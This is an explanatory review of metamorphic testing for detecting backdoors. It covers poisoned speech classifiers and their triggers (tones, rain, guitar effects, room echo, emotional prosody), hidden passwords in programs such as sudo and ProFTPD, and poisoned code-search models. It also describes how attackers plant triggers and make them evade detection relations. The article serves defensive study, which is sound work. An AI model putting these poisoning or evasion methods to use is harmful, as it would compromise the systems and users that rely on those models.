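# Metamorphic testing for hidden triggers in speech models: which relations detect backdoors and which miss them

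## Testing without known answers, and hidden triggers in speech models

Metamorphic testing is a way to test software when nobody knows the correct outputs. The tester runs the program on one input, changes that input in a controlled way, runs the program again, and checks whether the two outputs are related as a correct program's outputs would be. Software engineers have used the method since the late 1990s on compilers, search engines and scientific software. More recently, speech security researchers have arrived at a similar procedure for catching recordings that exploit a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular sound or alteration of sound. The researchers alter a suspicious recording and check whether the model's label changes.

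### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is a means of deciding whether an output is correct, such as a table of known answers, a second program or a human checker. Often no oracle exists, or the one that does is impractical to use. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), the technical report that introduced the method, uses route-finding as an example. Suppose a program reports that the shortest path between two points in a large network has length 34. Anyone can check that the path exists, but listing every alternative to confirm that none is shorter soon becomes impossible, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the network. If the connections run both ways, however, the shortest path from A to B must be the same length as the shortest path from B to A. If the program gives two different lengths, it has a bug, which the tester can detect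 without knowing the true length.

In the report, Chen and colleagues argued that testers studied the test cases that exposed an error but ignored the ones that passed, even though these also hold information. One example is a program that looks up numbers in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. A bug makes it skip an entry whenever it moves to the upper half of the list. A search for 25 correctly returns position 6. Searches for the numbers on either side, 18 and 40, should then return positions 5 and 7, but the program finds neither number.

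Suppose a program computes sines to 100 digits, and for the input 1.234 it returns a number that begins 0.9438. A pocket calculator can confirm the first few digits, but the tester has nothing to check the rest against. However, sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every x, so the tester can run the program again on π − 1.234, which is about 1.9076, and compare the two results, allowing for rounding in the last places. If they differ at the sixtieth digit, at least one of them is wrong, although the comparison does not show which. In this example, 1.234 is the source input, π − 1.234 is the follow-up input, and the identity is the metamorphic relation, a property linking the outputs that a correct program should give on two or more related inputs. A pair of outputs that breaks the relation is a violation. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) point out in *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field, that the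 fact that a sine always lies between −1 and 1 is useful for catching errors but is not a metamorphic relation, because it concerns only one input at a time.

A program that satisfies a relation may still be wrong. One that returned 0.5 for every input would pass the test above but fail a different relation, sin(−x) = −sin(x), so a tester's success depends heavily on the choice of relations. According to the 2018 review, one early metamorphic test of compilers found a single fault in the widely used GCC compiler, while a later one with a better-chosen relation found over 100 in GCC and its rival LLVM. Chen and colleagues also cite a study of six programs in which three to six diverse relations were enough, on average, to reveal at least 90% of the faults that a true oracle could have revealed.

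Relations need not be equalities. A search for hotels in Sydney returns 1,671 results, and a tester cannot tell whether that list is complete. But if the tester repeats the search with a four-star filter, every hotel in the new list should also be in the old one. A hotel that appears only after filtering violates the relation. The review also mentions work with relations that hold only with some probability, and speech models need this looser kind. A good speech recogniser should usually give the same answer when a fan is running in the background, but it need not always do so. A violation is therefore evidence of a fault, not proof as it would be for the sine program.

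### How a backdoor gets into a speech model

Most of the speech models that researchers have tested for backdoors take a recording and return one label from a fixed list, such as a command word, a speaker's identity or an emotion. They learn to do this from large collections of labelled recordings, and attackers usually plant a backdoor by tampering with a small part of the collection, which is called poisoning. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (Huang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack with "angry" as the target label. The attacker adds a trigger, in this case a short piece of synthetic speech, to some of the training recordings and labels them "angry" whatever emotion they convey. The model is then trained as normal. Because the trigger reliably occurs with "angry" in the poisoned data, the model learns that association along with the legitimate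 ones. It then labels a happy sentence "angry" if the trigger is present and "happy" if it is not.

The attacker does not need to touch the model. Many speech datasets come from volunteers, and many companies pay others to train their models or start from a model that someone else has published. The attacker also needs only a small share of the data. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) poisoned less than 1% of a training set, and every triggered input received the attacker's label, an attack success rate of 100%.

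Ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor because they measure the share of held-out recordings that the model labels correctly, and none of those recordings carries the trigger. In the ten-word version of the same experiment, the larger network scored 95.71% when Koffas and colleagues trained it on clean data and slightly higher, between 95.82% and 95.85%, when they trained it on poisoned data. With a thirty-word vocabulary, the same network's accuracy fell from 95.14% to as low as 93.52%, with wide variation between runs. Koffas, Pajola and colleagues (2022), in *Going In Style*, trained 432 poisoned models and found an average loss of 0.24 points on a standard accuracy measure, a loss of more than 2 points in 23 of them, and a worst case of 4.87. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an average loss of 0.67 points in *STEP*, whose experiment with seven triggers supplies much of the evidence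 in later sections. Somebody with a clean copy of the model might notice the larger of these drops, but the buyer of a finished model has no clean copy, and 93.5% would not look low on its own.

When the tester has the training data, inspecting it works better, because a volunteer who plays a clip of "stop" labeled "off" will notice the error. Some attackers avoid this by altering only recordings that already belong to the target class, so that every label is correct. The resulting backdoor tends to be weaker. In the 2022 study, it was effective with only two of the six triggers that Koffas and colleagues tried.

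### What a trigger can be

The simplest triggers are sounds laid over the speech, such as a steady sine tone or an ultrasonic tone that people nearby cannot hear. Koffas and colleagues used a 21 kHz tone in their 2021 study. A digital recording can hold only frequencies below half its sampling rate, so a 21 kHz tone needs more than 42,000 samples a second. Speech datasets commonly have 16,000, so they converted their dataset to a higher rate before adding the tone. When Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, tried a 21 kHz tone on 16 kHz recordings, it succeeded 14.58% of the time with one network and 2.45% with another. It is therefore a little puzzling that *STEP* reports 100% success for an ultrasonic trigger on a corpus of 16 kHz speech. Either the experimenters raised the sampling rate first or the model learned from some lower-frequency trace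 of the tone.

An added sound can also be an ordinary one, such as the rain, whistle and bird call that Xin and colleagues used. With rain as the trigger, the model gave 99.22% of triggered inputs the attacker's label, while its accuracy on benign inputs fell from 92.82% to 92.24%. The researchers also recorded people speaking over summer cicadas and found the backdoor still worked. Such a backdoor can activate with no attacker present, for example when it starts to rain. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) applies the same idea, with sounds such as a dog bark or an ambulance siren, to large general-purpose audio models that other developers adapt to their own tasks.

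Other triggers change the whole recording. In the 2022 study, Koffas and colleagues passed speech through electric-guitar effects such as chorus, distortion and phaser, an attack they named JingleBack. They describe a tone as something a recording has and a style as something the recording is. What the effect does at each moment depends on the speech, so there is no separate clip for a tester to find and cut out. *STEP* describes JingleBack as a convolution with a music jingle, which does not match the original description. A room's echoes can also serve as a trigger. *Devil in the Room* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed TrojanRoom, an attack whose trigger is a room impulse response, the pattern of echoes that a particular room adds to any sound made in it.

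Spectral triggers alter the balance of frequencies in the speech. *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced PBSM, the spectral trigger that recurs in the detection literature. PBSM raises the pitch of the speech and adds a short high sound that the speech masks. Because it both adds a sound and changes the whole signal, it overlaps with the two earlier families, and the boundaries between families are generally loose.

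The least obvious triggers lie in how a person speaks. *EmoBack* (Schoof, Conti and colleagues, 2024) used emotional prosody as the trigger, meaning the changes in pitch, loudness, pace and pauses that make a voice sound sad or angry. It attacked speaker identification models, which predict who is talking. In the paper's scenario, a suspect under police surveillance could adopt a sad voice and be identified as an innocent person. The attack succeeded up to 98.9% of the time, and accuracy on benign speech stayed at 86.4% or above. The poisoned recordings were genuine emotional speech with false labels and no artificial sound. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) makes one particular person's voice the trigger in the speech recogniser Whisper.

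### What a tester can see and measure

Most commercial speech services return only a predicted label. This gives a tester hard-label black-box access, which means the tester can send in recordings and read the labels but can't see probabilities, the model's internal workings or its training data. If rising background noise lowers the model's confidence in "stop" from 98% to 55%, for example, the tester can't detect the change because the label is still "stop".

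A tester can partly make up for the lack of known answers by submitting many altered copies of one recording to the model. The flip rate is the share of copies that receive a different label from the original. If the model labels the original "stop" and 3 of 20 altered copies something else, the flip rate is 15%. This measure doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so it works equally well for words, speakers and emotions.

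A tester may want to judge a single recording or the model itself. Wang and colleagues judge recordings, asking whether a given recording carries a trigger for a given model. If it does, the attacker has already supplied the trigger, and every altered copy of the recording tests it. Judging a model means asking whether it has a backdoor at all, and a tester who has only benign recordings may never come near the trigger. One second of speech at 16 kHz is a string of 16,000 numbers, and the trigger could be a tone, the sound of a room or the speaker's mood. Correctly identifying one recording as triggered is enough to show that the model has a backdoor, but correctly passing a thousand recordings as benign does not show that it has none.

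Researchers score tests of single recordings with two numbers, which a small invented example can illustrate. Suppose a tester has five triggered recordings, with flip rates of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 25%, and five benign ones, with flip rates of 40%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The example treats a high flip rate as suspicious, which is correct for an invariance relation, where the label should stay the same when recording conditions change. For a change relation, where the label should tend to change when other sound overlays the speech, a low flip rate is suspicious instead.

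The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random triggered input scores as more suspicious than a random benign one, with ties counting as half. In the example, the triggered recording has the higher flip rate in 24 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 96%. The exception pairs a triggered recording at 25% with a benign one at 40%. Guessing gives 50%. If the AUROC is far below 50%, benign inputs usually score as more suspicious, and a tester who knew this could reverse the score to get a good test.

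The equal error rate, or EER, is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent. With five benign and five triggered recordings, a threshold of 50% gives no false alarms and one miss, while a threshold of 22% gives one false alarm and no misses. A threshold of 30% gives one of each, so both error rates are 20%, which is the EER. Neither error rate reflects how rare attacks are. Suppose that one recording in a thousand is triggered and the tester works at an EER of 5%. Every thousand recordings will then produce about 50 false alarms and at most one real detection.

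Metamorphic testing is needed because the tester usually doesn't know the right label for a recording. Speech models are used on recordings that nobody has labelled by hand. When a model attributes a call to a certain speaker, the tester usually has no independent way of knowing who made the call, and for an emotion there may be no correct label that two listeners would agree on. Even spoken words can be hard to check. Listeners in the 2022 guitar-effects study recognised 95% of the untouched clips, but between 45% and 89% of the clips that carried a trigger, depending on the effect, so listeners were least reliable where the tester most needed them. Even if the tester found that a label was wrong, that alone would not show whether a trigger or an ordinary mistake had caused it, since a model with 93% accuracy mislabels 7 benign recordings in every 100.

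## Two kinds of relation and what each predicts about a trigger

A tester can check what a label depends on without knowing whether the label is right. If a model labels a photograph "mouse", the label should depend on the mouse and not on the desk around it. *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to define two metamorphic relations for image classifiers. Under the change relation, painting over only the object should change the label or make the model less certain of it. Under the invariance relation, painting over only the background should leave the label the same. Speech researchers use the same two kinds of relation to look for triggers.

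### The relations in images

Tian and colleagues located objects using boxes that people had already drawn around them in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. To test the change relation, they made three follow-up images by filling the box with black, grey or white. They made three more for the invariance relation by filling everything outside the box in the same way. They counted a violation when at least two of the three images broke the relation. They had also tried software that removes an object and fills the gap with plausible scenery, but it left recognisable traces of the object.

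Three models produced 1,392 violations of the change relation and 15,198 of the invariance relation. Two graduate students checked samples of these to see whether the images had been altered correctly. For the change relation, the object was gone in 419 of 654 cases, a precision of 64.1%. For the invariance relation, the object was intact in 1,030 of 1,069 cases, or 96.4%. Most of the false positives came from the boxes. In 181 of the 235 failed cases for the change relation, the photograph contained several objects of the same kind and only some of them had been painted out. For example, a picture labelled "confectionery" still showed plenty of it. The invariance relation doesn't have this problem, because one surviving object is enough to justify the label.

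The students judged the altered images, not the models' reasons for their labels, so the precision figures are weaker evidence about the models than they seem. They are still a reason for caution with speech, because an unchanged label isn't suspicious if the alteration leaves some of the content in place.

Tian and colleagues mention backdoors as one example of a model relying on the wrong thing. The backdoored model gives the attacker's label whenever a yellow square is in the background. The study tested 21 ordinary published models, so it did not measure how well the relations detect such a trigger. Either relation should expose it, though, because the trigger and the object are in different parts of the picture. Painting over the object leaves the square in place, so the label would stay the same, which violates the change relation. Painting over the background removes the square, so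 the label would go back to that of the object, which violates the invariance relation.

### From pictures to recordings

In a recording, the trigger and the speech usually occupy the same moments and often the same frequencies, so testers cannot isolate either one and instead alter the whole recording. For the change relation, Wang and colleagues mix in a second person's speech, which competes with the first speaker's words and voice. For the invariance relation, they apply alterations that a good speech model should tolerate, such as added noise, room echo, a small change of speed, or a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies.

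Other parts of the image method also do not carry over to speech. Tian and colleagues had the right answers, so they could mainly test images that the models had labelled correctly. A speech tester does not have the right answers and, with hard-label access, cannot see the model's confidence fall. *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, relied heavily on confidence. It applied up to 38 alterations to an image and combined the falls in the label's probability and rank into a graded score. With labels alone, the nearest equivalent is the flip rate over many altered copies.

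The most important difference is that the tester no longer knows what an alteration does to the trigger. Painting over a mouse is certain to leave a yellow square in the background untouched. Mixing in a second voice might leave a trigger working or drown it out, and a filter might remove a trigger or pass it unchanged. The test result therefore depends on how well the trigger survives an alteration compared with how well ordinary speech does.

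### When a relation can expose a trigger

A derivation that does not come from any of these papers makes the comparison exact. For a given alteration, let *c* be the chance that a benign recording keeps its label, and let *s* be the chance that the trigger still determines a triggered recording's label.

Benign recordings then flip at a rate of 1 − *c*. A triggered recording starts with the attacker's label. If the trigger keeps control after the alteration, the label does not flip. If the trigger loses control, the model goes back to labelling the speech itself, and the label flips from the attacker's choice to the true class or something near it. Triggered recordings therefore flip at a rate of about 1 − *s*, and the difference between the two rates is

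(1 − *s*) − (1 − *c*) = *c* − *s*.

If *s* is greater than *c*, triggered recordings flip less often than benign ones, and the trigger is over-robust. If *s* is less than *c*, they flip more often, and the trigger is fragile. If the two are equal, triggered and benign recordings flip equally often, so the relation cannot detect that trigger, however strong the backdoor is.

The derivation assumes that the true class differs from the attacker's target. If "stop" is the target and the speaker really says "stop", the label stays the same even when the trigger fails. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) makes the same restriction for images. It defines "transformation robustness", which is equivalent to *s*, as the share of triggered images that still receive the target label after an alteration, counting only images whose true class is not the target.

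The derivation also assumes that a failed trigger rarely lands on the target label by chance. If failures in a ten-word recogniser landed evenly on all ten labels, one in ten would land on the target and produce no flip, so an expected flip rate of 75% would drop to 67.5%. In a model that distinguishes hundreds of speakers, the effect almost disappears. The assumption is least safe when an alteration pushes many recordings towards one label. If heavy filtering makes a model label most inputs "silence", and "silence" is also the attacker's target, most triggered recordings will keep their label whether or not the trigger still works.

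A tester needs both kinds of relation because *c* limits how far each type of trigger can stand out. Since *s* lies between 0 and 100%, the difference *c* − *s* must lie between *c* − 100% and *c*. If 95% of benign recordings keep their label under a mild filter, a fragile trigger can stand out by up to 95 points, but an over-robust one by only 5. If only 10% keep their label under another alteration, the limits are 10 points for a fragile trigger and 90 for an over-robust one. Invariance relations, where *c* is high, are therefore good for finding fragile triggers, and change relations, where *c* is low, are good for finding over-robust ones.

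A tester can measure *c* by altering benign recordings. Measuring *s* requires a triggered recording, so a tester without one knows the limits of each relation but not where a particular trigger falls within them.

### A worked example

Suppose one model's trigger is a steady tone and another's is the echo of a particular room. The tester mixes other speech into each recording as a change relation and applies a low-pass filter as an invariance relation. The numbers below are invented.

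| Alteration | Trigger | *c* | *s* | Benign flip rate | Triggered flip rate | *c* − *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in speech | Tone | 30% | 95% | 70% | 5% | −65 points |
| Mixing in speech | Room echo | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Low-pass filter | Tone | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Low-pass filter | Room echo | 95% | 25% | 5% | 75% | +70 points |

The tone is still audible under a second voice, so recordings with the tone keep their label in 95% of the mixed copies, while benign speech keeps its label in only 30%. This difference makes the triggered recordings stand out. Mixing doesn't detect the echo, because the second voice did not pass through the attacker's room and covers up much of the echo. Recordings with the echo therefore lose their label as often as ordinary speech does.

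The filter gives the opposite results. The 1 kHz tone is well below the filter's cutoff, so it passes through and the model responds to filtering as it would with benign speech. The echo loses the high frequencies that the model had learned to associate with the attacker's label, so the label flips in 75% of triggered recordings and 5% of benign ones. A tester who used only one of these alterations would miss one of the triggers.

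A flipped label is therefore suspicious after filtering, while an unchanged label is suspicious after mixing, so the tester has to keep the two results separate. Suppose the attacker had chosen a 6 kHz tone, which the filter removes entirely. The labels of triggered recordings would then flip in 5% of mixed copies and 100% of filtered ones, compared with 70% and 5% for benign speech. These differences run in opposite directions, so combining the copies into a single flip rate would largely cancel them out, giving 52.5% for triggered recordings and 37.5% for benign ones.

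If the tester makes one altered copy of each recording and treats a flip as suspicious, the AUROC is 50% plus half of *c* − *s*. For the echo under the filter, that is 50 + 35, or 85%. For the tone under mixing, it is 50 − 32.5, or 17.5%, which becomes 82.5% when the tester reverses the score. More copies can improve these figures, but the gain is limited because copies of one recording tend to behave alike. A *c* of 95% might mean that every benign recording flips once in 20 tries, or that one mumbled recording in 20 flips every time. In the second case, making more copies of the mumbled recording will not make it look less suspicious.

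Which kind of relation an alteration tests can depend on the model. Noise that is mild for one model may make speech unrecognizable to another, and *c* then falls so low that the tester is unknowingly using a change relation. Wang and colleagues suspect that something like this happened when they tried a detector built for images on speech, because its corruptions damaged the speech more than they damaged the triggers.

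### A blind relation in a real experiment

Li and colleagues' image experiments include a real example of a relation that exposes one trigger and misses another. They were trying to disable triggers, not detect them, but their measurements give *s* directly and put limits on *c*. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with a grey and black square of 3 by 3 pixels as the trigger. The attack succeeded every time on untransformed images. Flipping each image reduced the success rate to 1.1%, while accuracy on benign images fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. At least 82.9% of the benign images must therefore have been labelled correctly both before and after the flip, so *c* − *s* was at least 81.8 points. Moving the square by two or three pixels was also enough to bring the success rate below 50%.

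Li and colleagues also tried an attack that poisons only images from the target class. It succeeded on 95.6% of unaltered images and 95.7% of flipped ones. Flipping lowered accuracy on benign images from 91.3% to 90.5%, so at most 99.2% of them can have kept their label. Flipping could therefore have made triggered images look more fragile than benign ones by at most 3.5 points. When they instead shrank the images slightly and padded them back to size, the same attack's success rate fell to 3.7%.

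An attacker can also change *s*. Li and colleagues randomly altered the poisoned images before training so that the model learned the trigger in many positions and sizes. The resulting backdoor could evade their own defence. To escape an invariance relation, a trigger only has to survive about as often as ordinary content does.

### Why a single violation proves nothing

Software testers usually define a metamorphic relation more strictly than this. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) calls it a "necessary property" of the function under test, and *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019) describes relations as properties that must hold. The sine identity is such a property, so *c* is 100% and one violation proves a fault.

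No such guarantee exists for speech or images. Among the 18 single-label models that Tian and colleagues tested, between 8.79% and 18.83% of correct classifications violated the invariance relation, and between 0.63% and 2.00% violated the change relation. These models were not known to have backdoors, but they had learned ordinary shortcuts, such as relying on the background when the object was small. Whether a particular image violated a relation also depended on how it was altered. For one model, using fifteen fill colours instead of three raised invariance violations from 5,394 to 6,612.

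A single flip is weak evidence of a trigger, as the invented echo trigger shows. Filtering flips the labels of 75% of recordings with the echo trigger and 5% of benign ones, so a flip multiplies the odds of a trigger by 15. If one recording in a thousand is triggered, a flip raises the chance from 0.1% to about 1.5%. A stable label under mixing is even weaker evidence. It occurs in 95% of recordings with the tone and 30% of benign ones, so it multiplies the odds by only about 3.

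Testers of other unpredictable programs have had the same problem. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a review of 62 studies, notes that an oracle based on output statistics cannot determine whether any single test passed. The usual solution is statistical metamorphic testing, which Guderlei and Mayer introduced in 2007. The tester runs the source and follow-up inputs many times, then uses a significance test to decide whether the two sets of outputs differ by more than chance would explain.

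Rehman and Izurieta (2025), in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, applied the method to two programs that train networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. One of their relations is that slightly blurring all the images should make no real difference to the results. Each training run starts from random values, so two networks trained by the same correct program may disagree about a patient, and a single before-and-after comparison cannot test the relation. Rehman and Izurieta therefore trained 30 networks on the original images and 30 on the altered ones, and compared the two groups' answers for each test X-ray.

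In the illustration, 5 of the 30 original networks output "normal" and 25 output "pneumonia". For the 30 networks trained on altered images, the counts are 7 and 23. A chi-square test gives a probability of about 52% that a difference at least this large would occur if the alteration had no effect. Rehman and Izurieta count a violation only when this probability is below 5%, so this pair passes. It would have failed if at least 12 of the networks trained on altered images had output "normal".

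They then planted seven faults in each program, and their relations together detected six of the seven in both. The missed fault made every network give the same output for every X-ray, so altering an X-ray could not change the result. They also compared tests that use only labels with tests that use the networks' probabilities. For the first program, individual relations detected between none and four of the seven faults with labels alone, and five or six with probabilities. Fourteen faults are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap suggests that tests with hard-label access detect fewer faults.

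A speech tester can't copy this procedure exactly because the model is already trained and the tester cannot retrain it 30 times. The model will normally return the same label if it receives the same recording twice, so the variation has to come from the alterations and the choice of recordings. The tester then compares the number of flips for a suspicious recording with the number that is normal for benign ones.

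Suppose the invented benign rates still apply, and the tester makes 20 mixed copies of a recording and 20 filtered copies, each with a different filter setting. If the copies flipped independently, a benign recording would flip in four or more of the filtered copies only 1.6% of the time, so four flips would be suspiciously many. It would flip in ten or fewer of the mixed copies 4.8% of the time, so ten flips would be suspiciously few.

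These cut-offs would produce false alarms more often in practice than the percentages given, because copies of one recording do not flip independently. Wang and colleagues avoid assuming independence by running the same alterations on a set of benign recordings and learning the normal pattern of flips from them.

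## Metamorphic tests that found backdoors in programs and code search

Two studies outside speech explicitly use metamorphic testing to look for backdoors, and both rely on an invariance relation. One tests ordinary programs, and its relation detected every backdoor that the test inputs triggered. The other tests code search models, and about four in five of its warnings on its main model were false.

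### A hidden password in a program

In an ordinary program, the attacker writes the backdoor into the code. Attackers who broke into the distribution server of vsFTPd, a file-transfer program, added code that gave full control of the machine to anyone whose username contained ":)". Testers can generate odd inputs like this one with a fuzzer, which runs a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and checks for crashes. But a well-written backdoor doesn't crash the program, so a fuzzer can trigger one without detecting it.

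*ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuzzer to check the metamorphic relation that inputs of the same family should have similar effects on the program's surroundings. A family is a set of inputs that the program is supposed to treat alike. ROSA measures the effects by the types of system call the program makes. System calls are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. A program cannot reach files, networks or other programs without them, so a useful backdoor has to make some.

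The paper's example is sudo, a Unix tool that lets a user run a command as another user after typing a password. The attacker adds a few lines that accept the password "let_me_in" even when the real password check rejects it. All wrong passwords form one family, because sudo should respond to each with an error message. The tester records the system calls for one wrong password and then tries others. "let_me_in" is also a wrong password, but sudo starts a new process and runs the command. The system calls differ from those recorded for the first password, which violates the relation.

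Sudo also takes usernames, commands and many optional settings, so nobody could list all its families by hand. ROSA approximates them in two phases. In the first, which lasted one minute in the main experiment, the fuzzer explores the program and ROSA saves inputs that take new paths through the code. These inputs represent the program's normal families. In the second phase, which lasted up to eight hours, ROSA matches each new input to the saved input whose path differs from it at the fewest points, then compares the system calls the program makes on each. If the program calls "read" and "open" on the new input but only "open" on the saved one, ROSA reports the difference.

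If the first phase is too short, ROSA misses some normal families and later reports harmless inputs. If it is too long, the fuzzer may set off the backdoor and ROSA will save the triggering input as normal. This happened in 10 of 180 runs, but it never prevented detection, because other triggering inputs did not match the saved ones.

### What the fuzzer contributes

Kokkonis and colleagues assembled ROSARUM, a benchmark of 17 backdoors. Seven were real, taken from router software and attacks on open-source projects. The other ten were synthetic. One was the sudo example, and a researcher outside the project planted the other nine, which the team searched for without knowing how they worked. ROSA found all 17, taking 1.5 hours on average in the runs that succeeded. An expert had to check about 7 suspicious behaviours per run, at roughly two minutes each. For the file server ProFTPD, one report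 showed the server launching a shell with full privileges after an input containing the command "HELP ACIDBITCHEZ".

The team compared ROSA with Stringer, a tool that scans a program for suspicious text without running it. Stringer was nearly 2,000 times faster, but it found only 4 of the 17 backdoors and left an average of 308 pieces of text to check.

ROSA needed tailored starting inputs to find one of the 17 backdoors, which was in a Belkin router. It missed that backdoor in all ten runs with standard starting inputs, but found it in seven of ten when the researchers supplied inputs aimed at the part of the program that reads web addresses. Across the whole experiment, 156 of 180 runs succeeded. The other 24 failed because the fuzzer never produced an input that set off the backdoor. The relation detected the backdoor in every run where the fuzzer did produce such an input.

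ROSA's success therefore depends on the fuzzer, which can find a trigger like "let_me_in" by using clues from the program's code. Nine bytes can take about 5 × 10²¹ values, far too many to try. But modern fuzzers can split the comparison into single characters and detect that the program gets further through its code with each correct one. Guessing one character at a time takes at most 9 × 256, or 2,304, attempts. A speech model that returns only labels gives a tester no comparable feedback on partly correct guesses.

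Fuzzers also fail when they can't tell that an input is getting closer to the trigger. The backdoor in the compression library xz responds only to a message with a valid cryptographic signature, which a fuzzer cannot forge in a reasonable time. Kokkonis and colleagues left it out of the benchmark for that reason, so "all 17" does not include one of the best-known recent backdoors.

An attacker could also try to evade the relation by writing a backdoor that makes exactly the same types of system call as the program makes for a normal input. Kokkonis and colleagues cannot rule this out. But ROSA still detected several of their 17 backdoors that used only common system calls, because those calls were unusual for inputs of that family, even though they were normal for the program.

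### Comparing with an earlier version

An unusual response can occur without a backdoor. In *Bringing Automatic Detection of Backdoors to the CI Pipeline*, a talk on later work, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) described a fuzzer that sent a web server a request with an enormous declared length. The server used different system calls from usual to discard the request, which made it look suspicious. The previous version of the server responded in the same way, so the latest code change was not responsible.

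Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, tested their tool Lily on 13 programs. Lily reports a behaviour only if it is both unusual for the new version of a program and absent from the previous one. On safe code changes, checking only for unusual behaviour gave false alarms in 14% of runs, and checking only for new behaviour gave them in 10%. Requiring both cut the rate to 0.2%, while Lily still caught the planted backdoors in 90% of its ten-minute runs. The combination works well partly because the two checks fail on different programs. On ProFTPD, the check for unusual behaviour gave 393 false alarms and the check for new behaviour gave 19, while on one part of the PHP language the counts were 0 and 502.

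Lily can find only backdoors that were added after the version it uses for comparison. It also needs a clean set of normal inputs. When the researchers put 100 triggering inputs into that set, detection fell from 90% to 54%. A speech detector that learns normal flip rates from supposedly benign recordings could fail in the same way if some of them contained the trigger.

The nearest equivalent in speech would be an earlier, clean copy of the model. Few buyers have one, and the comparison would be less exact, because separately trained networks disagree on some inputs even when neither has a backdoor.

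### Rewording a search for code

A code-search model takes a request in English, such as "get file from data dump", and ranks pieces of code by how well they match. These models learn from public code, which anyone can contribute to. *MT4DP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for a backdoor with one part in the query and one in the code. The attacker picks a common word, such as "file", and a harmless-looking code pattern, then publishes many examples that combine both with a security flaw. A model trained on these examples ranks code containing the pattern higher when a query includes "file", which makes programmers more likely to copy the flaw.

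Ordinary users activate this backdoor when they type the trigger word, so the attacker has to choose a common one. This gives the tester a short list of candidate triggers. MT4DP tests queries that contain any of the ten most frequent query words, which include "file", "data", "list" and "string".

The relation is that queries with the same meaning should return consistent rankings. MT4DP rewrites each query in two ways. One version replaces the suspect word with a rare synonym, whichever of 20 candidates the model treats as closest in meaning. The other replaces it with a mask, a placeholder whose meaning many language models learn to infer from the surrounding words. An attacker is unlikely to have chosen a rare word, so neither version should activate the backdoor. MT4DP then takes the 50 best matches for the original query and re-ranks them for each rewritten query.

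The score combines how far each piece of code moves in the ranking with how much its similarity to the query changes. If a piece moves *r* places and its similarity changes by *d*, its movement is

*r*^0.7 × *d*^0.3.

MT4DP scores each piece of code by multiplying its movement under the synonym by its movement under the mask. In the paper's example, the piece with the attacker's pattern fell from 25th place to 34th under the synonym, and its similarity fell from 0.64 to 0.31. Under the mask, it fell to 36th, with a similarity of 0.46. The two movements are about 3.3 and 3.2, so the score is 10.7. MT4DP rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and averages them over the 50 pieces of code. The average for this query was 0.11, above the threshold of 0.09, so MT4DP flagged the query.

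The threshold is the mean score of all the queries tested, so some queries will exceed it even in a clean model, unless every query scores the same. A flag can show that a query is more suspicious than others, but not that the model has a backdoor. Chen and colleagues also included similarity in the formula to catch changes too small to affect the ranking, but the formula multiplies its terms, so code that keeps its rank scores zero however much its similarity changes.

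In a preliminary experiment, Chen and colleagues trained one clean model and one poisoned model and gave both 100 pairs of queries that differed only by a synonym. In a collection of 1,719 pieces of code, the top 50 results moved by an average of 100.8 places in the poisoned model and 86.9 in the clean one. The backdoor is hard to detect this way because harmless rewording moved the results a lot even in the clean model, and the backdoor increased that movement by only 16%.

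### How good the code-search results are

Chen and colleagues report an average accuracy of 75.18%, precision of 19.45% and F1 score of 27.32%. Precision is the share of flagged queries that are poisoned, meaning they contain the attacker's word. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of poisoned queries that the test flags.

In each test, 100 of 1,000 queries were poisoned, so calling every query clean would give 90% accuracy, flagging queries at random would give about 10% precision, and flagging every query would give an F1 of 18.2%. MT4DP is therefore less accurate than a test that never flags anything, but its precision is about twice that of random flagging. The paper emphasises that MT4DP's F1 is 191% higher than that of the best rival method, ONION, but ONION's average F1 was only 9.39%, about half the score for flagging everything.

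The averages cover only CodeBERT, one of three models in the study. The paper does not directly state how often MT4DP flagged poisoned and clean queries, but these rates can be calculated from its results for separate attacks. The table gives averages over eight attacks on each model. The flag rates for CodeT5 are approximate because some of the figures published for it are inconsistent.

| Model | Poisoned queries flagged | Clean queries flagged | Precision | F1 |
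|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN, an older type of network | 64% | 18% | 28.3% | 39.3% |
| CodeBERT | 46% | 22% | 19.4% | 27.3% |
| CodeT5 | 42% | 27% | 15.1% | 21.4% |

On CodeBERT, a flag roughly doubles the odds that a query is poisoned, which is weak evidence wherever attacks are rare.

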